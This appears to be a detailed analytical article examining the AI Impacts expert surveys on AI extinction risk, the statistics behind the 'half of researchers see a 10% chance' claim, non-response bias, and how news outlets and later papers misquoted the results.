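The Techdirt article gives more space to the funding objection. Weiss-Blatt lists the organisations that had supported AI Impacts, most of them concerned with the long-term dangers of AI. One was the Future of Life Institute, whose head, Tegmark, had quoted the survey. She also reports that the FTX Future Fund had pledged up to $250,000 for the 2022 survey, and that AI Impacts at first thanked the fund, then changed the note when the money never arrived. She compares a survey of AI risk by people who fear AI to research on vaccine safety by an opponent of vaccines.

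In the FAQ, Grace agrees that it is generally reasonable to ask where money comes from, but says she and her colleagues had little reason to please their funders because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. She adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to the respondents, to get more of them to reply. She argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then feel obliged to the donors to reintroduce it.

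This answers the charge, for which nobody has produced evidence, that AI Impacts bent the results for money. It doesn't answer Weiss-Blatt's other point, that the surveyors held the same views as their funders. Grace believed that AI was "decently likely to literally destroy humanity", and someone with that belief might unintentionally write questions that make disaster easy to imagine. The order of the questions could be one example, since people read about dangers from AI shortly before estimating the risk of extinction.

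However, the surveyors' opinions matter less because outsiders can check the results. AI Impacts published the questionnaire and the dataset, where Weiss-Blatt found the numbers she used to criticize it. It also asked questions whose answers were awkward for people who share its concerns, which surveyors who wanted only alarming results would have had little reason to do. Grace and colleagues report that in 2022, 59% of the people who were asked attributed concerns about future risks from AI "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research.

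### Researchers who did not reply

The most serious objection is that the people who replied may have been more worried than those who didn't. AI Impacts heard from 738 people and not from 3,533. If half of the respondents give at least a 10% chance and nothing is known about the others, arithmetic allows almost any result:

- If none of the people who did not reply would have given 10% or more, the true share is half of 17%, or about 9%.
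- If all of them would have, the true share is that 9% plus the 83% who did not reply, or about 91% without rounding.

Nobody believes either extreme, and the same calculation would discredit almost every survey with a low response rate. But it does show that the numbers alone can't justify the phrase "half of AI researchers", which assumes that the majority who didn't respond think roughly as the respondents do.

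It is more useful to calculate how the true share depends on how much more likely worried researchers were to reply. If *s* is the share of respondents who give at least 10%, and these researchers are *k* times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share is *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). With *s* at one half and *k* at 3, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5), or 25%.

Suppose that 1,068 of the 4,271 researchers AI Impacts contacted, a quarter, would give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that the other 3,203 would give less. If about 34.6% of the first group and 11.5% of the second reply, AI Impacts receives 369 answers from each group, for an overall response rate of 17%. It would then report that half of its respondents see at least a 10% chance, twice the share among all the researchers.

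| How likely worried researchers are to reply, compared with others | True share if half of respondents are worried |
|---|---|
| Two thirds as likely | 60% |
| Equally likely | 50% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 40% |
| Twice as likely | 33% |
| 3 times as likely | 25% |
| 5 times as likely | 17% |

EA Forum readers argued about which row is realistic in January 2024, under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which announced the next round. A commenter called lilly was sceptical of any survey with a 15% response rate, and thought unconcerned researchers were probably less likely to open this one. lilly added that leading medical journals usually want a response rate of at least 60% for surveys they publish. AI Impacts usually replies that low rates are normal for large surveys of experts, but that shows only that ESPAI is no worse than similar surveys, all of which might be biased.

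Another commenter replied that a threefold difference was implausibly large, because the invitation had described the topic only as progress in AI. The biggest differences between groups of researchers, such as junior and senior authors, were about 1.5 to 1, and the commenter expected the effect of opinions to be no larger. In the table, that would put the true share between 40% and 60%. The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, since a strong opinion about a survey's subject could affect the decision to answer more than career stage does, though only if people knew or guessed the subject.

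### Grace's evidence against a large bias

Grace's 2025 FAQ makes the fullest case that the bias is small, mostly using evidence from the 2023 round. Her first argument is that people deciding whether to take part were told little about the survey's content. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", and the opening page of the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire was just as vague. The 2023 invitation linked to earlier surveys, but Grace says the linked pages did not give extinction much prominence. A researcher who had read about the claim in the press could still have recognised the survey. This is a reason to trust the 2022 round more on this point, because the claim was not yet famous when its invitations went out.

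People could also look at some questions before deciding whether to take part. AI Impacts reports that about 15% of those who opened the 2023 questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages without giving an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction.

Grace's second argument is that few people quit the survey partway through. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last page. Grace reasons that if many researchers disliked questions about extinction enough to refuse a survey that might contain them, more people should have left when such questions appeared. This is good evidence, although it is easier to decline an invitation than to abandon a survey after ten minutes of work and give up a payment of about $50.

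Grace also considers who might have been especially eager to reply. People who work on AI safety often know the survey, and a few wrote to make sure that their colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said that they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the answer she would expect from nearly everyone in that field. Even if all of those respondents were worried and none belonged in the sample, removing them would shift the median to what is now about the 45th percentile, which was still 5% for the 2023 extinction questions taken together.

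Her best evidence comes from respondents at the other end of that scale, who said they had thought about such machines "a little" or "very little", meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. They are very unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey because they feared AI. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. So the median would probably have been 5% even if no one with a strong interest in the danger had answered.

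The result for this group addresses bias from people who take part because they are worried, but not from people who stay away because they find the whole subject foolish. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take the survey after reading its questions, is one such person. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they did not want to take part. Only 12 out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent what they expected such research to lead to. One opposed advocacy for slowing AI, and the other thought "long-term" risks drew attention away from "systemic problems".

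Twelve people are far too few for a reliable estimate, but Grace takes the result to mean that something like 10% of non-respondents might have such motives, and says even this would have a small effect. The 2022 numbers support her: if a tenth of the 83% who did not reply stayed away for this reason, they make up about 8% of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered below 10%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share answering 10% or more would be about 46% instead of 50%.

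Differences in response rates between demographic groups affected the results in different directions. Women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate in 2023, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Only about a tenth of the people invited were women, so their lower response rate can't have changed the result much. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, at 84% of the overall rate, but their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher. If they had replied as often as others, the survey's results would have been slightly more alarming.

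### How far the evidence covers the 10%

All of this supports a median of at least 5% in 2023 better than it supports a median of 10% in 2022. The difference is clearest in the completion rates. Grace and colleagues report that 536 of the 738 respondents, or 73%, finished the 2022 survey, compared with 95% the following year. The FAQ gives the 95% figure and says the other rounds were very similar, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that about 95% finished in 2022 too.

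The extinction questions came near the end of the 2022 survey, so the missing 27% could have changed the result. The share who gave 10% or more on the control question would drop from 51% to 37% if all of them had answered below 10%, and rise to 64% if all of them had answered 10% or more.

However, the mention of extinction probably wasn't why most of these people left. The outcomes question, in the third part of the survey, was the first to mention it, and 559 people answered. More than 90% of those who saw a question answered it, so at most 621 people saw this one. If AI Impacts meant to show it to everyone, as it did in 2023, at least 117 people had already left, during questions about when machines would match human workers and how fast progress would be after that. That leaves at most 85 people who could have left after extinction came up. If all 85 left because they thought the idea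 absurd, and would have answered below 10%, the share would drop to about 44%.

The median answer from people who had thought little about the subject was also about 5%. Grace's median for them combines three versions of the extinction question, including the control question, and she does not give their median for the control question alone. The 2023 result also cannot show who chose to reply in 2022, though the surveyors recruited people in much the same way both times.

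The word "half" is also fragile because only about 82 of the 162 people, just over 50%, gave 10% or more. If worried researchers were even 5% more likely to reply than others, the true share would be slightly below half. Grace's argument about people who work on AI safety involves removing the most committed tenth, which here would be about 17 people. If all of them had given at least 10%, 65 of the remaining 145 would be left, or 45%. The same test leaves the 5% median in 2023 unchanged, but it would lower the 10% median.

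The 5% figure is also open to doubt. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If those people were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, the share among everyone invited would be only half, and a gap of that size is within the range of differences in response rates between demographic groups. Grace's argument therefore depends heavily on the evidence from people who had thought little about AI risk, which suggests that opinions about the danger made little difference to who replied.

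It is reasonable to conclude that a large minority of the researchers invited in 2022, and perhaps half of them, would have answered 10% or more to the control question. The share would be as low as one in ten only if worried researchers had been about nine times as likely to reply as their colleagues, and nothing in the evidence suggests a difference that large. The survey can't establish that the share was exactly half. The EA Forum commenter who rejected the threefold difference argued that even if the true share in the later round were half the reported one, the error would be comparable to others in the survey, and readers should not have expected the result to be more precise than that.

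### Corrections

Weiss-Blatt called on The New York Times and Time to correct the essays by Harari and colleagues and by Tegmark. Neither publication is known to have done so. Harris, Raskin and Tegmark are not known to have issued public corrections either, although Harris told Kara Swisher not to trust one survey when she challenged him about it.

The New York Times had a stronger reason than Time to publish a correction, because its essay misstated both who had answered the question and how many had. An editor could have confirmed both errors from the survey's page and dataset. Tegmark's sentence in Time needed a smaller change, from "AI researchers" to "AI researchers who answered", and a mention of disempowerment.

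AI Impacts did not use its results page to ask for corrections. On 26 May 2023, a month after Weiss-Blatt's article, the page still listed the New York Times essay among the survey's notable citations, without mentioning the essay's errors. In 2025 Grace warned in the FAQ, without naming anyone, that reducing the results to a "risk of extinction" can mislead, because many respondents may have had other catastrophes in mind.

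The known corrections are in forum posts. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* contrasted how calm machine-learning researchers seem in public with the idea that "half of us" see at least a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe. Readers objected that this was half of the people who had agreed to take a survey, and that worried researchers might be more likely to take it. The writer had thought this was obvious, but changed the text to say that the figures came from a survey.

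A LessWrong writer first wrote in a post that a "median 10%" believed AI would cause extinction, which confused the share of people with the probability. After a reader objected, the writer changed this to 48% of respondents who gave "a median 10% chance", then to 48% who gave at least a 10% chance, and left the earlier wording struck through. The reader then pointed out that the 48% came from the outcomes question, while the post was now quoting the control question.

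## The 2023 survey and how its results were quoted, from January 2024

### The October 2023 survey

AI Impacts ran a much larger round of ESPAI in October 2023, about five months after the first fact-checks. Grace and colleagues describe it in their 2025 paper in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research. The 2022 round had gone to a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team wrote to every author it could reach from the previous year's meetings of those two conferences and from four other venues: the International Conference on Learning Representations, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence and the Journal of Machine Learning Research.

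The team had working email addresses for 18,459 people, and 2,778 of them (15%) answered at least one question. According to AI Impacts' results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team first tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to one random group of 1,003 people and nothing to another group of the same size. A substantially larger share of the group offered money replied, so the team offered everyone $50. It had also registered its planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to pick the calculation with the most striking result after seeing the answers.

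Nearly everyone answered the outcomes question. Near the end of the survey, each respondent also got one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment. Two of these, the broad question and the control question, had the same wording as in 2022. The third was new. It added "within the next 100 years" to the broad question, which addressed the complaint that the question had no time frame. About half the respondents saw the broad question, and about a quarter saw each of the others.

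| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes ("extremely bad", assuming HLMI exists) | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Broad | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Broad, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The paper's summary gives the last column as a range, stating that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The 38% comes from the outcomes question and the 51% from the control question, so the range shows how much the answers vary with the wording, not a margin of error around a single result. A writer who quotes only the upper end is reporting only the answers to the control question.

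The paper also makes a mistake that had caused trouble before. Its summary gives the shares of respondents who saw "at least" a 10% chance, but the section on extinction describes the same shares as those who gave a "greater than 10%" chance. The second wording can't be right for the control question, because the median answer would then be above 10%. A chart in the appendix labels the shares correctly, as "10% or higher".

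### What the repeat does for the 2022 claim

The 2023 result on the control question is almost the same as the 2022 result behind the claim. About 340 of 661 people gave 10% or more, compared with just over half of 162 people the year before. The 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the share among researchers willing to reply was probably between 48% and 55%. The objection that the claim rests on too few answers is therefore much weaker.

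The result holds for only one wording of the question. On the broad question about AI in general, the share was 47%, with a range of about 44% to 50%. With a 100-year limit, it was 41%. Someone could correctly have said in 2024 that half of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment from a loss of control over AI. Saying the same about AI in general, as Harari, Harris and Raskin had in The New York Times, would have slightly overstated the share.

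The larger sample also helps explain why respondents gave higher answers to the narrower question. In 2022 the gap between the two means could have been due to chance. In 2023 the gap was 3.2 points, and by the same calculation its standard error was √(23²/1321 + 26²/661), or about 1.2 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The phrase "human inability to control" evidently leads people to give higher numbers, so part of the difference between "half" and "47%" comes from the wording of the question rather than from respondents' beliefs about the danger.

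The statistic from the outcomes question had looked safer in 2022, but it held up less well in 2023. Vox and The New York Times had used that question, which had 559 answers, to report that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad result. A year later that share was 38%, and the mean had dropped from 14% to 9%. With samples of this size, a ten-point fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. A general loss of worry does not explain the fall well either, because the means for the broad and control questions hardly moved. AI Impacts says it changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, which may have affected the answers, as may the addition of four new venues. Grace and colleagues report that people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the whole sample, but the comparison in their appendix covers predicted dates for AI milestones,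 not estimates of catastrophe.

The 100-year question helps test an older objection, that respondents were thinking of a small yearly risk that builds up over a thousand years. If they were, estimates should have been much lower when the question set a limit of one century. The mean was only slightly lower, at 14.4% instead of 16.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Either most respondents expect any catastrophe to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the time limit. Different people answered the two questions, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

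A repeat by the same team can rule out bad luck in the first sample, but any faults in the method will affect both rounds. The surveyors used the same wording and recruited people in the same way, and once again about 85% of the people they invited did not reply. The claim had also been in the news during the year before the 2023 survey, so some respondents may have had the 10% figure in mind when they answered.

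### From "half" to "5%"

AI Impacts published the results on 4 January 2024. Its Twitter post, which DailyAI reproduced, gave the median first: "Median 5% or more on advanced AI leading to human extinction or similar." AI Impacts then wrote that about a third to a half of respondents gave "over 10%", repeating an error in the paper. Most news stories led with the 5%. According to Scientific American, that month's headlines were all variations on the idea that researchers see a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

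The medians were identical on the two extinction questions that AI Impacts asked in both 2022 and 2023. However, journalists had switched from quoting the share of researchers above a threshold to quoting the median, and mostly from the control question to the others. A reader who remembered "half of researchers say 10%" from 2023 could easily have concluded that the experts had become calmer.

The change of headline led to new mistakes. Felton's story for the science site IFLScience, *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2024), called the 5% the "mean prediction" for both the broad question and its 100-year version. The 5% was the median, and the means were about three times as high. Felton described the event itself more carefully than most, quoting the question with its reference to disempowerment. IT Brew's *What's so scary about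 AI besides human extinction* (2024) made a milder version of the same error when it said experts "only offered an average estimate of 5%". A median is one kind of average, but most readers will take "average" to mean the mean.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* attached the 5% to the wrong question. Its first sentence describes AI becoming "uncontrollable" and wiping out humanity, which is close to the control question, whose median answer was 10%. The story also dates the survey to December instead of October.

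Several other stories used a different result, that 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more. The headline of FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) keeps the words "at least", but the text below it says almost 58% of respondents gave "a 5% chance". Business Insider wrote that they had put the threat at "around 5%". Both descriptions are inaccurate, because about two thirds of those people, or 38% of all respondents, gave 10% or more. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* made the same mistake when it attributed "a 5 percent chance" to "over 1,500" researchers. That number probably refers to the 58% of people answering the outcomes question, or about 1,560, who gave 5% or more.

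The Washington Examiner's short news item *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* reported the result accurately. It said that a majority saw "a 5% or greater chance" and made clear that the estimate was about machines smarter than humans. It also quoted Grace, who had told New Scientist that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" matters more than the exact percentage. FOX 9 and Business Insider also cite New Scientist, so at least three of these stories apparently drew on one earlier report.

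Compared with the errors of 2023, most of these made researchers seem less worried than they were. The habit of dropping disempowerment continued unchanged.

### Later quotations, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, the news site Semafor made the mistake Grace had warned about in March 2023, confusing a probability with a share of people. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) originally reported that 5% of AI researchers believe the technology will lead to extinction, when 5% was the median probability they gave. Semafor corrected the sentence and explained the mistake at the foot of the article. It is the only news outlet known to have corrected a version of the statistic. The new sentence still leaves out disempowerment. The article's figure of "nearly 3,000" experts is a little high but not seriously misleading, because about 2,640 people answered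 one of the three extinction questions.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a planned textbook on AI safety, write that AI researchers estimated "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". They cite Wikipedia and two other secondary sources for the survey. They keep the time limit and the word "mean", but leave out disempowerment, which the survey question also covered. The mean and the median, which was 5%, are both correct summaries of the 655 people's answers, but the mean is almost three times as large. A student who followed the reference to Wikipedia would not find the original question, and might never learn the median or how many people answered.

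Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe the survey results both carefully and loosely in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a halt to the most advanced AI development. In their discussion of risks, they report that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and they add that the question assumed machines able to outperform humans at all tasks, which few writers have mentioned. But in their introduction they say that "many" experts think there is "around a 10% chance" of future AI advances causing extinction, and they base their argument on that figure. The phrase "future AI advances" comes from the broad question, where the median was 5%. "Many" is vague enough to be defensible, since 47% gave 10% or more, but some of those people gave far more than 10%, and the question also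 covered disempowerment.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) quotes the survey most accurately. Kestin and Soares wanted to use the question themselves, and they asked people at a Harvard book talk for their own estimates to compare with the survey's. They give the broad question word for word, with its median of 5% and mean of 16.2%, and state that 1,321 of the 2,778 people who took the survey answered it. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book discussed at the talk, so he had no obvious interest in publicising a median as low as 5%.

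Their own result shows how much such estimates depend on who is asked. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer beforehand was already 40–60%. Kestin and Soares attribute much of the gap to the kind of person who attends such a talk. They had also changed the question, telling respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded and offering seven ranges instead of a blank space for a number. Quoting "median 50%" beside "median 5%" leaves out these differences.

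### Objections in Scientific American

The January 2024 Scientific American article that reported the suspicions about AI Impacts' funding also covered the main objections to the new survey. Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take part, pointed out that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He said almost any answer to such questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

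The assumption does not seem to have raised the numbers. It applies to the outcomes question but not to the three extinction questions, and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more was lowest on the outcomes question. Dietterich's broader point, that asking about extinction promotes the idea of it, fits the results better. Extinction or permanent disempowerment is one kind of extremely bad outcome, so a consistent person should rarely give it a higher probability than all extremely bad outcomes together. Yet the mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9% when people divided 100% among five outcomes, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment was between 14% and 19% when they were asked about it directly and gave a single number. Seeing good outcomes on the list probably reminded people of other ways the future could go. The medians differ much less, so the effect seems to come mainly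 from people who gave high answers.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it invites "baseless speculation" about extinction without describing how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. This vagueness makes the answers hard to judge, because two people who both write 10% may be thinking of unrelated events. It is less clear that the vagueness inflates the estimates, since the control question, which comes closest to naming a mechanism, drew the highest ones.

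Van Erven also called talk of extinction a smokescreen that hides more urgent problems. Grace replied that different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful", and that at least one survey should measure whether most researchers take the danger seriously. The questionnaire partly supports her. About half of the respondents rated eleven possible harms over the next thirty years, and 86% thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%, and authoritarian control of populations at 73%. The ratings do not show whether respondents thought these harms especially likely or especially bad. Still, journalists could have used them to report researchers' nearer worries, and van Erven's complaint applies more to the headlines than to the survey.

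Grace and colleagues largely accept the objection that respondents have no method for making such forecasts. They describe the respondents as experts in AI, not in forecasting, and add that specialists often forecast poorly even in their own subject. They also document how unstable the answers are. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116, although occupations are made up of tasks. Some forecasts with dates have since proved wrong. Grey and Segerie note that respondents in 2022 thought AI was years away from writing a good high-school history essay, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months. This is evidence that respondents predict the speed of progress poorly, but it does not show whether they overestimate or underestimate the danger.

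Scientific American's last group of objections was about who chooses to answer. Margaret Mitchell guessed that busy senior people would reply less often, and the 2023 data support this. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. Of these highly cited researchers, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents and 48% of those with twenty or more years in their field. The wider evidence on non-response suggests a modest bias at most.

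When asked about the ties to effective altruism, Grace said such criticism was "probably hard to head off". She said she had written what she considered one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that opinions within AI Impacts vary more than outsiders assume. Her answer is relevant to the charge of bias, but the published questions and data are better evidence because readers can check them without trusting anyone's account of their own opinions.

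### The problem of small probabilities

A more technical doubt is whether people who write "5%" mean anything like one in twenty. Ezra Karger and colleagues tested how the form of a question affects such answers in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). As AI Impacts describes the experiment, the researchers first told some college graduates how rare other events are, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then asked them to write their own estimates as "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who had answered in the ordinary way. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, which would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

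If the same happened with AI researchers, the survey's figures would mean very little. Grace takes the result seriously but gives several reasons to doubt that it explains a median of 5%. One is that people with a tiny chance in mind would enter 0% or 1%. She also asks whether, if 5% stands for less than 1%, 10% stands for less than 2%, and what 50% would then stand for. She argues that it would be strange if all these people were trying to express tiny numbers, and almost as strange if the high answers were sincere and only those near 5% were not.

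The argument from the higher answers is good but incomplete. On the broad question, 53% of people answered below 10%. If they had all really meant something minuscule, the median would be minuscule too, even with the higher answers taken at face value. Under the same assumption, the median of the control question would still be 10%, because 51% of people answered 10% or more. The mean for the broad question would also stay above 10%. The much-criticised 10% is less open to this objection than the 5% that replaced it in the headlines, because few people would write 10% when they meant one in a million.

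Grace's other reasons concern the experiment itself. She calls its result extreme and surprising, and knows of only one study that found it. Even if other studies confirm it, researchers would still have to show that the lower answers are more reliable. An example about lightning may correct people's sense of scale, or it may pull their answers towards the number in the example. The experiment also changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so either could have caused the effect. Its participants were members of the public, and AI researchers, who work with probabilities, may be harder to sway.

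She adds that if a few examples of rare events lowered people's estimates for good, people who had thought longer about AI risk should give lower numbers, because they would have come across such examples. In the survey, those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. But this evidence is weak because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people may think about a danger because they already fear it. The size of the difference is also uncertain. In one table in their paper, 71% of the group that had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, so the group's median must be above 10%. In another table, what appears to be the same group has a median of 5% for the same outcome, so the two tables can't both be right.

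These arguments make it unlikely that most respondents meant a negligible risk and wrote 5% by mistake. They are weaker evidence that respondents already held a settled belief when they took the survey. Surveyors could test this by giving the lightning example and the "1 in X" format to a random part of the next ESPAI sample. The published results for 2023 include no such test.

### What respondents mean by extinction

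Grace concedes that many respondents may not have had literal extinction in mind, and lists this among the survey's main limitations. AI Impacts deliberately added disempowerment to the extinction questions to cover every future that would effectively be the end of humanity, including those in which some people survive.

Her evidence comes partly from respondents' written comments, some of which described other disasters. In her experience, AI researchers also express more concern about things other than extinction. She notes that the word "extinction" may make people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does. A reader told of a 5% chance of extinction may picture a machine that kills everyone, while the respondent may have been thinking of a dictatorship that uses AI to hold power forever, and measures that would prevent one might do nothing to prevent the other.

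The survey paper is worded less cautiously than the FAQ. It repeats Grace's inference from 2022 that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined were extinction or something comparable. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how much of the total probability was for death and how much was for loss of power. The paper also puts these results under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", and the 2023 results page lists them under "Human extinction". Journalists in a hurry would have found the same shortened label in 2024 as in 2022, and most of them used it.

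## Surveys with other questions and the estimates quoted in 2025 and 2026

### The University College London survey

By 2026, people who doubted that AI researchers fear extinction could quote a figure of 3%, from a University College London (UCL) survey described in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2024, the UCL team asked researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% of those who answered named existential risk.

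The team collected 43,325 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv since 2020 and wrote to 99,516 of their authors, chosen at random. This group is broader than the conference authors in ESPAI because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. A quarter of respondents did not describe their jobs as mostly involving AI.

The UCL survey's response rate depends on who is counted. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, the share who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3% finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited. AI Impacts cites this last figure as 4% in its FAQ. ESPAI's 15% in 2023 counts everyone who answered at least one question, so the two figures are not comparable. The matching UCL figure must lie between 5.3% and 7.6%, which makes ESPAI's rate two to three times as high, though AI Impacts paid its respondents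 and the UCL team did not. Most people invited to either survey did not reply, so anyone who rejects ESPAI for that reason should also reject the 3%.

The team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, with up to three per answer, so every percentage is small. The most common worry, malicious use, appears in 10.6% of answers. Existential risk comes sixteenth with 3.4%, or about 126 answers, just behind inequality and the "black box" nature of AI models, both at 3.8%. ESPAI's control question also covered disempowerment and loss of control, which the UCL team counted separately under "disempowerment" (1.0%) and "alignment and control" (4.0%). Adding both to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, though some of the alignment answers probably concerned lesser harms.

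These answers are consistent with a median of 5% or 10%, because naming a main worry is different from estimating a probability. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may be more troubled by fraud and fake news, which already exist. Another may give extinction only a 1% chance and still name it as their main worry because nothing else would be as bad.

Researchers' answers about misinformation depended heavily on the form of the question. In the 2023 ESPAI, 86% of the people asked thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 8.8% of the answers in the UCL survey named misinformation as the main worry. When the UCL team also gave its respondents a list of possible harms and let them choose several, disinformation was among the top three.

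The 3% is still hard to reconcile with the idea that half of researchers firmly believe in a 10% risk. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so a researcher who believed in that risk and ranked dangers by expected deaths would almost have to name extinction. If the two surveys reached similar people, most of those who answer 10% either don't rank their worries this way or don't hold the 10% as a settled belief. Neither team asked the same people both questions, which would help to separate these explanations.

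The UCL respondents were also optimistic overall. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. This is compatible with ESPAI too, since 48% of the people in its 2023 round who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Tech Brew also reports that the UCL answers predate reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before replying. The same is true of every ESPAI round with published results.

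### What the UCL team thinks of ESPAI

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the kind of question AI Impacts asks. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and reveals little about how varied or uncertain their opinions are. In a footnote, they call Grace's FAQ "an interesting response" but do not address its arguments.

Grace and colleagues largely concede the first point. The second is weaker, because ESPAI's data show wide disagreement, even if most news stories left it out. But a fixed question prevents people from replying that they would rather discuss something else, which the UCL survey allowed.

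The UCL team also concludes that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. This is less clear because 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the team did not define, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

The 3% figure soon changed as it was repeated, this time to sound more reassuring. The team's own article for a British research programme, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". But the team had asked respondents for only their main worry, so someone who was very concerned about extinction and slightly more concerned about war would count among the 97%. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers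 Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) goes further and treats the researchers who named existential risk as their main worry as the only ones who worry about it at all.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a result that seems to point the other way. Of 111 AI experts, 77% or 78% (the paper gives both) agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, along with about 100 doctoral students, some personal contacts and the safety researchers at a Cambridge fellowship. The response rate was 10%.

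The statement's wording explains the 77% agreement better than the presence of safety researchers does. There were only about ten safety researchers, and the academics, who made up two thirds of the sample, agreed about as strongly as the whole group did. People can think that researchers should be concerned about a catastrophe whether they put its probability at 1% or 50%, and a catastrophe need not be extinction. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the group must have agreed with both statements. Field did not ask for probabilities, so the survey neither supports nor undermines the claim that half of researchers see a 10% chance of extinction.

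Field's other main finding is that the least concerned respondents knew least about AI safety research. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more about them. In support of the finding, the paper's abstract wrongly states that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. A table in the paper puts 63% in the categories "never heard of it" and "heard of it", which leaves 37% who knew at least a little about it. The 21% probably refers to people who knew it well or fairly well. Intelligibberish repeats the abstract's version.

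Field also restates the 2023 ESPAI result as roughly 40% of respondents giving a chance above 10%, when 38% had given 10% or more.

### Newer surveys

The obvious way to update the claim would be a new round of ESPAI. AI Impacts ran one in 2024 but is not known to have published the results by early December 2026. In July 2025 a forum user, AlexChalk (2025), asked in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* for recent surveys with results like ESPAI's 5%. Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". Until they appear, the latest ESPAI figures on extinction are those from October 2023. Using them to describe researchers' views in late 2026 assumes that those views have changed little during three years of rapid progress.

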